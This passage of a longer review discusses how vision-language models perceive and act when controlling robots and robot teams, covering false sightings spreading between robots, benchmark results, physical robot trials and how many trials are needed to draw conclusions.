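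A report can also go out of date. Robots in D-VLC send an update only when something changes. If B moves the cup and the message gets lost, A receives nothing, just as it would if the cup had not moved. Zhou and colleagues did not test lost or delayed messages.

One robot's perception error can spread to the whole team. If robot B mistakes a candle for a cup and reports a cup behind the cereal box, robot A can't check the report because the box blocks its view. B's reports are most useful to A when they cover places A can't see, but A can't verify those reports.

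Finally, a planner may assign the cup to A because A has a free gripper, although A's camera shows only the box.

### From true scene information to learned perception

A test can avoid most of these errors by taking scene information straight from the simulator. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024), a Meta benchmark of 100,000 household tasks for a robot and a human partner, tested language models with and without this help. People solved 93% of the tasks, while the best models solved 30% when they had neither the simulator's scene information nor its perfect movement skills. The models did worse without these aids and struggled to recover from grounding errors. But the 30% reflects clumsy movement as well as poor perception, so it doesn't show how much learned perception alone lowers success.

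Coordination caused some of the trouble. Two separately controlled agents took 1.3 times as many steps as a single agent because they tracked each other's actions poorly and did unnecessary work. Two people working together did better than one person.

These models are old, and later work on the same tasks has not settled the question about perception. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) studies what two-agent teams gain when an agent observes its partner, receives information from it or predicts what it will do. The study still uses the simulator's scene information and perfect skills, so no robot misreads an image and passes the error to its partner.

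### Choosing robots, planning and tracking movement

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *VIKI-R*, put images back into the test. Their benchmark, VIKI-Bench, has over 20,000 simulated tasks at three levels:

- Choosing robots: the model receives a picture of the whole scene and a task, and names the robots that should do it. Only the exact set counts.
- Planning: the model writes each robot's action at each time step. A plan counts only if it works and is no longer than the reference plan.
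- Tracking movement: the model receives one robot's own view and draws the paths that its arm and its partner's arm will take, as five points each.

The error in the last column averages three measures of the distance between the drawn path and the true one, in image coordinates.

| Model | Choosing robots (%) | Planning (%) | Path error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.4 | 16.2 | 504.6 |
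| GPT-4o | 18.4 | 17.5 | 115.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12.4 | 11.8 | 317.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.3 | 5.5 | 96.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.3 | 0.3 | 99.6 |
| The same after training (VIKI-R) | 93.0 | 69.3 | 77.8 |
| People | 98.0 | 96.5 | 59.7 |

Kang and colleagues do not count how many of the errors were visual. A model that chooses the wrong robots may have visually mistaken one robot for another, or it may not know that a four-legged robot without an arm can't pick up an apple. Running the first two levels without images would help separate these causes. The training results suggest that ignorance of the benchmark's rules mattered a good deal, since a 7-billion-parameter model learned to choose robots almost as well as people. Its planning generalised much less, with 95.2% of plans right in familiar scenes and 33.3% in scenes held out of training. The scores don't show whether it misread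 the new scenes or planned badly in them.

Tracking movement is the most visual level, and some models' low scores on it are suspect. Kang and colleagues conclude that Gemini and Claude can barely predict paths. But the prompt requires answers in pixels, and the mismatch of units that may have lowered Gemini's score in Embodied3DBench could also cause a huge error here.

VIKI-Bench also provides little evidence about sharing views. A debate between two agents scored 22.5% on choosing robots, against 18.4% for GPT-4o alone, but both agents saw the same picture of the whole scene, so neither had evidence that the other lacked. The correct choice depends on what each robot's body can do, so the benchmark does not test whether a planner notices that a robot can't see its target. In 100 tasks with real robots, which also tested only the choice of robots, Gemini 2.5 Flash again scored highest of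 four models, at 28%.

### Sharing short messages and maps

In July 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested D-VLC on three simulated searches: for survivors in ruins, for a clock and a garage in a home, and for a toilet in a hospital. The baseline, Geometric Greedy, used the same robots, detection, messages and motion planning. When no target was in view, Geometric Greedy sent a robot to the spot expected to uncover the most new space, while D-VLC used a VLM to choose the next place based on the task, the map and the positions of the robot's teammates.

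| What chose the next place | Successes in 30 trials | Average time of successful trials (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric Greedy | 20 | 377 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 185 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 26 | 201 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25 | 369 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 24 | 199 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 23 | 167 |

All five models beat the baseline, but 30 trials is a small sample. If Claude Opus 4.8 and the baseline were equally reliable, chance would still produce a gap as large as 27 against 20 about one time in 17. The time savings are clearer for most models. Much of the gain came from using the slow wheeled robot less. It took 2.4 to 5.0 high-level steps per successful trial instead of 12.1.

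The baseline's robots exchanged the same messages, so the experiment shows the value of a VLM's choices but not whether sharing helped. In *Does Peer Observation Help?*, Jin, Song and Wu (2026) tested sharing more directly by letting navigating agents exchange stored observations when their routes had a place in common. This substantially improved the agents' navigation.

Zhou and colleagues describe where D-VLC's failures arose but did not count them. In some trials the VLM missed or misclassified an object or doorway, or it found the right object but the software placed it at the wrong depth. In others the robots temporarily ran out of valid places to go, or a movement timed out. A missed doorway sends the team on another round of exploration, while a misclassified object can lead the robots to finish too early. One safeguard could also add errors, because if a camera image fails to arrive,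 the system sends the VLM the question without it. A VLM asked whether the clock is in view would then answer from the text alone, as in a text-only baseline.

### Treating a model's guesses as uncertain

Pu and colleagues use a VLM more cautiously, only to estimate where each object might be, and an optimiser plans the routes. In October 2026 they ran 100 simulated searches in five scanned buildings, with one, three or five robots looking for one, four or eight objects. Each search lasted at most 30 steps. The table gives the average share of objects found.

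| System | One robot (%) | Three or five robots (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser with GPT-5.4's guesses | 27.1 | 50.0 |
| Optimiser with Gemma-4-31B's guesses | 21.7 | 46.7 |
| The same with separate maps and separate plans | – | 40.3 |
| Ranking places by their visual match to the object | 25.8 | 31.1 |

The two Gemma versions give the fairest test of cooperation because they use the same model. Sharing the map and planning together raised the percentage of objects found by 6.4 points. The relative gain was 33% for teams of five but 4% for teams of three. Pu and colleagues switched off the shared map and the joint planning at the same time, so the results don't show which one matters.

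Even the best version found only half the objects, partly because of detection errors. In every version, GPT-5.4 checked each panorama for the objects. In the team searches with a shared map, its F1 score was between 0.38 and 0.45, so at least one of precision and recall must have been below one half each time. Both kinds of error last for the rest of the search. After a miss, the whole team rules out the right place. After a false "found", every robot stops looking for the object, and the team gets no credit for it.

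### How false sightings add up

In *Send Probabilities, Not Answers*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (November 2026) measured what happens when a team trusts every sighting. Each camera in a simulated room had its own copy of a VLM, which answered whether a certain object, such as a vase, was in its image. The team answered yes if any camera did. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a single camera wrongly answered yes for 7.0% of absent objects, a team of four cameras for 20.1%, and a team of 32 for 53.4%.

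If a camera gives a false alarm with probability f and the cameras err independently, then

chance that no camera gives a false alarm = (1 − f)^N

For f = 0.07, this is 75% with four cameras and 10% with 32. The measured decline was slower because errors cluster. A potted plant that looks like a vase may fool several cameras, while in another room nothing looks like a vase. Chang, Cheng and colleagues therefore let f vary between questions, following a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The chance of no false alarm becomes a product of N factors:

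β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × ... × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

Each factor is larger than the one before because every camera that answers no makes it more likely that the room contains nothing confusing. With α = 0.3 and β = 4, the average false-alarm rate is 7%, and the formula gives 80% for four cameras and 51% for 32, close to the measurements. Chang, Cheng and colleagues used data from only four cameras to predict the accuracy of larger teams. Their average error was 2.6 points, compared with 11.0 points when they assumed independence.

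They also compared ways of combining the answers. The table gives balanced accuracy, here over present and absent objects.

| How the team decides | 4 cameras (%) | 16 cameras (%) | 32 cameras (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model receives every image | 93.5 | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| Any yes counts | 89.1 | 80.2 | 73.3 |
| Majority vote | 78.7 | 81.0 | 80.4 |
| Two rounds of debate | 88.0 | 83.3 | – |
| A further call checks the images that got a yes | 89.9 | 83.4 | 78.1 |
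| A language model merges written reports | 89.7 | 80.5 | 73.5 |
| Software combines probabilities | 94.6 | 96.0 | 96.6 |

Debate and checking slowed the decline but did not stop it. The language model that merged the reports usually accepted any report that mentioned the object. Voting can instead reject a correct report. At the table, a majority of robots on the south side would outvote B, and the team would leave the cup behind.

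The last method asks each camera for p, the probability that its VLM gives to "yes", and adds up

s = −Σ ln(1 − p)

A camera with p = 0.999 adds 6.9 to s, more than five cameras with p = 0.7, which add 1.2 each, or 6.0 together. The team answers yes if s exceeds a threshold fitted to the number of cameras. A simpler version lets any camera decide alone, but only if its probability passes a strict cut-off, which was 0.97 for four cameras and 0.9999 for 32. This version is better at keeping a sighting made by only one camera, like B's. Of 69 objects that only one of 16 cameras could see, it found 60, the summed score found 50, and a vote with a fitted threshold found 36.

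The method needs a model that exposes its probabilities and a threshold refitted for each team size and camera layout. It also matters less when cameras rarely overlap. On photographs from the seven cameras around a car, accepting a yes from any camera scored 80.8%. Giving one model all the images scored 79.2%, and that model often missed things that only one camera showed. Robots searching separate rooms also have views that rarely overlap, but each robot takes many pictures. Five robots searching for 30 steps can check for an object 150 times. If the object were absent and each check had an independent 1% chance of a false "found", 78% of such searches would include at least one false report.

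### Copied reports and unsettled disagreements

Robots can count one sighting several times. Suppose B reports that the soup bowl is empty, A repeats this to a third robot, and the third robot treats the two messages as separate evidence. Under the update rule of Azran and colleagues, its belief that the bowl is empty would rise twice, although only B looked at the bowl. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (2026) addresses this problem for robots that hand objects to people. It tracks where each piece of evidence came from and tests whether an exact copy leaves the total evidence unchanged. Messages need to name the original observer as well as the latest sender.

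Retelling can also make an error worse. In *Visual Multi-Agent System* (2025), agents without bodies passed text descriptions of images to one another, and later agents amplified mistakes that began with one agent. The paper proposes that this happens because the image tokens that best preserve visual information become less important as the conversation goes on. Passing on some of those tokens with the text reduced the problem, which suggests that B should send A a crop of the cup as well as the word "cup".

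As another safeguard, *HM3D-M3* (2026), a test of team navigation, requires a robot to re-examine an object from within 2 m before reporting that it has reached a goal. The closer view may correct a mistake, but the same VLM makes both judgments, and if it mistakes a candle for a cup from 4 m, it may do so again from 2 m.

Robots can also end a disagreement without resolving it. Before a D-VLC search begins, one robot proposes a division of the work and the others review it. The drones' prompt instructs them to approve the proposal if the team has already heard their objection, even if the first robot has not fully dealt with it. This stops the robots from arguing indefinitely, but it can leave a valid objection unaddressed.

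### The missing experiment

Few studies have directly measured the spread of false reports through robot teams. In tests by Chang, Cheng and colleagues, the cameras took no action based on their answers. The robots that Zhou and Pu tested did act, but neither group counted the false reports or tracked what teammates did with them.

A better experiment would put three robots in a simulated kitchen and have one of them send a report at a known moment. The report would be true in some episodes and false in others, such as a report that a cup is on a shelf that is actually empty. In half the episodes, a teammate could check the shelf by turning its camera. Researchers would record how many teammates acted on the report, how long it took a teammate to correct it, and whether the team finished the task. To study disagreement, they would have two robots send conflicting reports and vary which one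 had a clear view.

The false reports should include the VLM's own mistakes as well as invented ones. A teammate can disprove an invented cup by looking at the shelf, but if one robot mistakes a candle for a cup, a teammate running the same model may make the same mistake. The experiment would also need far more episodes than D-VLC's 30 per method. If false reports cut success from 80% to 65%, researchers would need about 135 episodes with true reports and 135 with false ones to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the drop.

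## Trials on physical robots

A simulator can run the 270 episodes of such an experiment unattended. With physical robots, someone has to put the objects back after every attempt, so most experiments include only tens of attempts. Physical trials also introduce problems that simulators usually leave out, such as reflections in glass, lost frames and images that are several seconds old by the time the model answers.

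The company Andon Labs ran an early trial, Butter-Bench, in 2025 on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot. The best model scored 40% and people scored 95%. The six models, since replaced by newer ones, included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to DIGITIMES. It also reports that language models controlling robots can misjudge terrain, fall down stairs and fail to recognise that they have wheels. A fall doesn't prove poor vision, because a model may detect the stairs correctly but fail to account for its wheels.

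### A robot dog in an office

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) describes failures whose causes are easier to identify. The researchers, from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, tested 12 models, mostly in simulation, and also ran some of them on a physical Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot.

In one physical task, the robot started about 7.6 m from a table marked with a large blue X, facing away from it, and had to walk to within a metre of it. Models usually turned until the table came into view and then walked towards it. The most common failure was stopping too far away, as it was in HumanCLAW among models that found their target. Older models also drifted off course, and some reported getting nearer to the table while walking away from it.

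Two runs ended when a person stopped the robot. In the first, Claude Opus 4.6 was steering with a green crosshair drawn at the centre of the camera image, which had helped it keep straight in a hallway. When a small trash can appeared ahead, the model recognised it, reasoned that it was to the left of the crosshair and concluded that the way was clear. The robot walked into the can, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

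The model needed an object's distance as well as its direction from the crosshair to tell whether the robot would hit it, because the robot has a width. For example, if the robot is 30 cm wide and its camera has a focal length of 320 pixels, an object 3 m away and 40 pixels left of centre is 40 × 3 / 320 = 0.375 m to the side, and the robot will pass it. At 1 m, the same 40 pixels mean 12.5 cm, which is less than half the robot's width, so the robot will hit it.

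In the second run, the robot happened to face a glass door opposite the table. Grok 4.1 Fast recognised the table in the door's reflection but mistook where it was, and sent the robot towards the glass.

Berman and colleagues also tried laying a colour map of estimated depth over the camera image. Opus 4.6 often discussed the colours sensibly, but at a corridor turn with plants and a water cooler, it ignored the colours and turned towards the obstacles.

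No model completed a full loop of the office corridors using vision alone with any harness that Berman and colleagues tried. Some models walked past the opening where they should have turned. Others mistakenly treated the turn into the next corridor as complete, so they turned again or set off in the wrong direction. Berman and colleagues attribute these failures to vision and memory together. A single image can show a corridor opening, but the model also has to keep track of whether it has gone through it.

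Delay makes all of this harder on a physical robot. A call with one or two images usually took 5 to 15 seconds without reasoning, and Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds per turn with high reasoning. Berman and colleagues paused the simulated balancing and walking tests while waiting for the model, which is impossible in a real office. A robot walking at 0.5 m/s covers 5 m during a ten-second call, so it must either stop after each short move or act on an image of a place it has left.

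### Results by level of control

The simulated tests show how much a score depends on what the model has to control. The table gives four of the set-ups.

| What the model controls | Result |
|---|---|
| The joints of a humanoid, directly or through code | No model ever got the robot up from the floor |
| Small movements of an arm's gripper, chosen from images | 0 to 5.5% of 200 household attempts succeeded, depending on the model |
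| The same arm, by accepting, editing or replacing the movements that a VLA proposes | Far more successes, but fewer than the VLA had alone |
| The speed and direction of a four-legged robot that already knows how to walk | At most 54 points out of 100 on 11 navigation tasks |

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the best score in the second and fourth rows. It also succeeded in some attempts at three new tasks that the VLA never completed alone, so a supervising model can help when a task is beyond the VLA's ability.

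Berman and colleagues then gave the models perceptual aids. On the arm, depth maps and coloured object outlines made little difference. A cursor helped more. The model could move it over the gripper camera's image to get the name and distance of the object at that point, which raised Mythos Preview's success from 6% to 32% of 50 attempts. But the simulator supplied the object names and distances, and a real detector would sometimes name the wrong object.

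A line of text giving the robot's heading in degrees was the most reliable navigation aid, and it helped every model. A camera behind and above the robot raised Mythos Preview's score by 10.7 points and Opus 4.7's by 5.8, but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.6. This view helped most on tasks where the robot had to keep track of its own position. A robot working alone doesn't have this view, but a teammate's camera could supply it.

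Perception does not account for all of the navigation failures. In one task, the model had no camera and had to write every movement command in advance from a map of a hallway. Models improved with practice on a short L-shaped course, but Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 never succeeded on a longer one, even after 20 practice runs.

Another test replaced the arm's images with descriptions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Older Claude models did better with the text, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. The newer models were using information in the images that the descriptions left out.

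### Writing a detector for a beach ball

A model can also write the software that handles perception. In August 2025, two teams of Anthropic staff, one with Claude's help and one without, had to connect to a robot dog's sensors, track its path, detect a beach ball and fetch it. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated most of these steps in June 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands.

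Opus 4.7 took under 10 minutes on the four steps that both human teams had finished, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it. The model got the camera and the lidar (a laser distance sensor) working, and it wrote a working ball detector even though it started from an outdated detection algorithm.

The program failed to fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked it, but with too little control to bring it back. To fetch well, the program has to notice that the ball has gone off course, relate the error to its last push and adjust the next one. Ilie and colleagues don't distinguish failures caused by misjudging the ball's position from those caused by pushing it badly. The sensors were probably good enough, since a colleague with more robotics experience programmed the robot to fetch the ball successfully.

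There were only three trials. A method that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding in all three, so the large time savings are more convincing than the claim that Claude is now "quite reliable" at these steps.

### Arms that steer from images

GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and people soon connected it to cheap robot arms. In one widely shared example, an OpenAI employee had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that the result was very good after five iterations and links it to the model's better spatial reasoning. Astra watched the canvas through a camera as it painted, so the task depended on vision, but a single video gives no success rate.

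Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports results on two simpler tasks. Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20. The block can be several centimetres off and still land in the bowl, whereas the puzzle piece has almost no room for error. Huxiu attributes the failures to fine contact and force control, but a position error of a few millimetres would produce the same failures, so the counts alone don't show the cause. Playground reports that the leading system's odds on precision tasks rose 21-fold between August and November 2026, so the puzzle result may already be out of date. Playground still counts most real-robot tasks as unsolved.

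*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes a small experiment that the data company Toloka ran in October 2026. In 20 fixed scenes, a two-armed robot had to pick one named object out of three and put it in the correct one of two containers. Astra wrote a conventional pipeline that combined a segmentation model for finding the objects with a 3D model of the scene and a motion planner. This pipeline succeeded 30% of the time. When Astra itself steered the arm from the images, it succeeded 90% of the time, at about $5 per attempt.

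Chance is not a plausible explanation for Astra's 18 successes against the pipeline's 6, but the difference is weak evidence that Astra sees better. According to Toropov, the pipeline was good at finding the right object and failed mostly because nobody had written rules for awkward shapes. It failed almost every time on clamps. The pipeline was also a modest baseline, since Toropov estimates that one engineer could build one like it in a couple of evenings. Astra's advantage was probably that it could look again and adjust its grip, which the arms in *Ego to World*'s robot trial could not do.

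Code can do much better than Toloka's pipeline did. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026), the ACE-CaP-0 preprint from November 2026 tested programs developed with Claude Opus 5.5 on a two-armed robot with three cameras. The programs succeeded in 92.1% of trials, with 30 trials of each of eight tasks. Unlike the scripts in Tsui and colleagues' tests, they had no simulator to supply the objects' positions. Because the model took no part in the trials, the result is evidence of what a VLM can build rather than what it perceives while a robot is moving.

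Artificial Analysis also started with a physical robot. In its AA-Robotics v0.1, from October 2026, language models controlled an arm in its laboratory. Its test with a simulated humanoid followed a month later.

### When the picture is bad

The same month, the evaluation platform RoboColiseum compared four general models as robot controllers. Its ranking comes from simulation, but one part covers problems that physical cameras also have. The testers dropped frames at random, covered part of the lens and added noise to the images. Sina's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026) gives the results. The last column shows how far each model fell below its score on following instructions under normal conditions.

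| Model | Overall score | Fall with degraded images (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.3 | about 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.0 | about 32 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.9 | about 77 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 66.9 | about 26 |

GPT-6.1 Sol scored 95.5 with clean images and about 18 with degraded ones, so a test with only clean images would not reveal its greatest weakness. Because the test mixes three kinds of damage, the scores don't show which kind Sol can't handle. Argon ran with less reasoning than the others because its higher setting was too slow.

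Except when the images were bad, the models had more trouble with manipulation than with seeing. Sol, Astra and Opus beat the best specialised robot controllers at following instructions and at spatial understanding. On general manipulation, however, the four models scored between 39 and 47, while the specialised controllers scored between 63 and 66. In a side test, Astra approached a cooking pot at an awkward angle until the testers told it how to grip the pot. It then lifted the pot by its handles with both hands.

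The testers also removed parts of Astra's harness. Without depth, its success on ten simulated tasks fell from 90% to 80%, a difference of one task if each ran once. Removing its history did more harm, cutting its success at fitting blocks into a box from all four test layouts to two. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating nearly the same placing movement. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that removing a step in which Astra checked its camera projection led to repeated grasps and dropped objects.

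The team then connected Astra to a physical ARX Lift2 robot with three depth cameras. Using only the colour images, Astra could choose, pick up, place and stack objects, though slowly. Towels and clothes were harder. Without depth, the gripper repeatedly closed on nothing. The folds succeeded once depth was added, but the testers had also changed some of the instructions between attempts, so depth may not fully explain the improvement. A longer folding sequence failed even though the robot had hold of the corners.

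### Outside the laboratory

Commercial robots mostly avoid these difficulties by working in places that suit them. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed the evidence for the research group Epoch AI in February 2026, before the newest models came out. It found robots already delivering food in several cities, carrying goods in warehouses and inspecting remote infrastructure with high reliability. Other robots could therefore complete the office loop that every VLM on the robot dog failed, but the deployed systems that the review describes as working well are purpose-built for simpler tasks.

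Robots that handle objects are commercially established mainly in warehouses, where picking can exceed 99% reliability. Amazon's Vulcan arm works in an area without people and calls for a human when it can't handle an item. Figure's humanoid sorted packages with a claimed 95% accuracy in an hour of uncut footage, taking about four times as long as a person would. Homes are harder because they keep changing. Robots have folded laundry and tidied in unfamiliar homes, but Rivière and Denain found almost no evidence that they can do other chores there.

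Some demonstrations may need less perception than they appear to. Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, showed a robot unlocking a door with a key. Rivière and Denain point out that the robot oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned those particular locks. A new lock would test whether the robot can see which way the slot runs.

Public accounts of accidents seldom establish that a VLM's perception was the cause. The trash can case is the clearest, because the model's written reasoning contains the mistake.

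### What twenty trials can show

Even Toloka's 18 successes in 20 attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Researchers would need about 200 attempts with each system to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 90% and 80%. At Toloka's price, those attempts would cost $2,000 in model fees, plus the wages of the person who resets the table.

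Resets also make the task easier, because after each attempt a person puts the objects back within reach and usually in view. The robot never has to find a cup that it knocked under a chair ten minutes earlier. If the same 20 scenes are used for both development and testing, the engineers can also unintentionally tune the system to those scenes.

*RoboArena* (2025) proposes spreading trials over many laboratories instead of standardising one, so that the test includes different rooms, cameras and lighting. It relies on volunteers to compare pairs of systems, and It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams did not finish the comparisons they had taken on. The leaderboard now marks systems with too few results, including one that was competing for first place.

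More trials would narrow the error bars but would not explain the failures. To explain them, researchers would have to publish each failed attempt with the image the model received, the text and the point it output, and the object's position as measured afterwards. In a laboratory, someone can measure that position with a tape measure before clearing the table.
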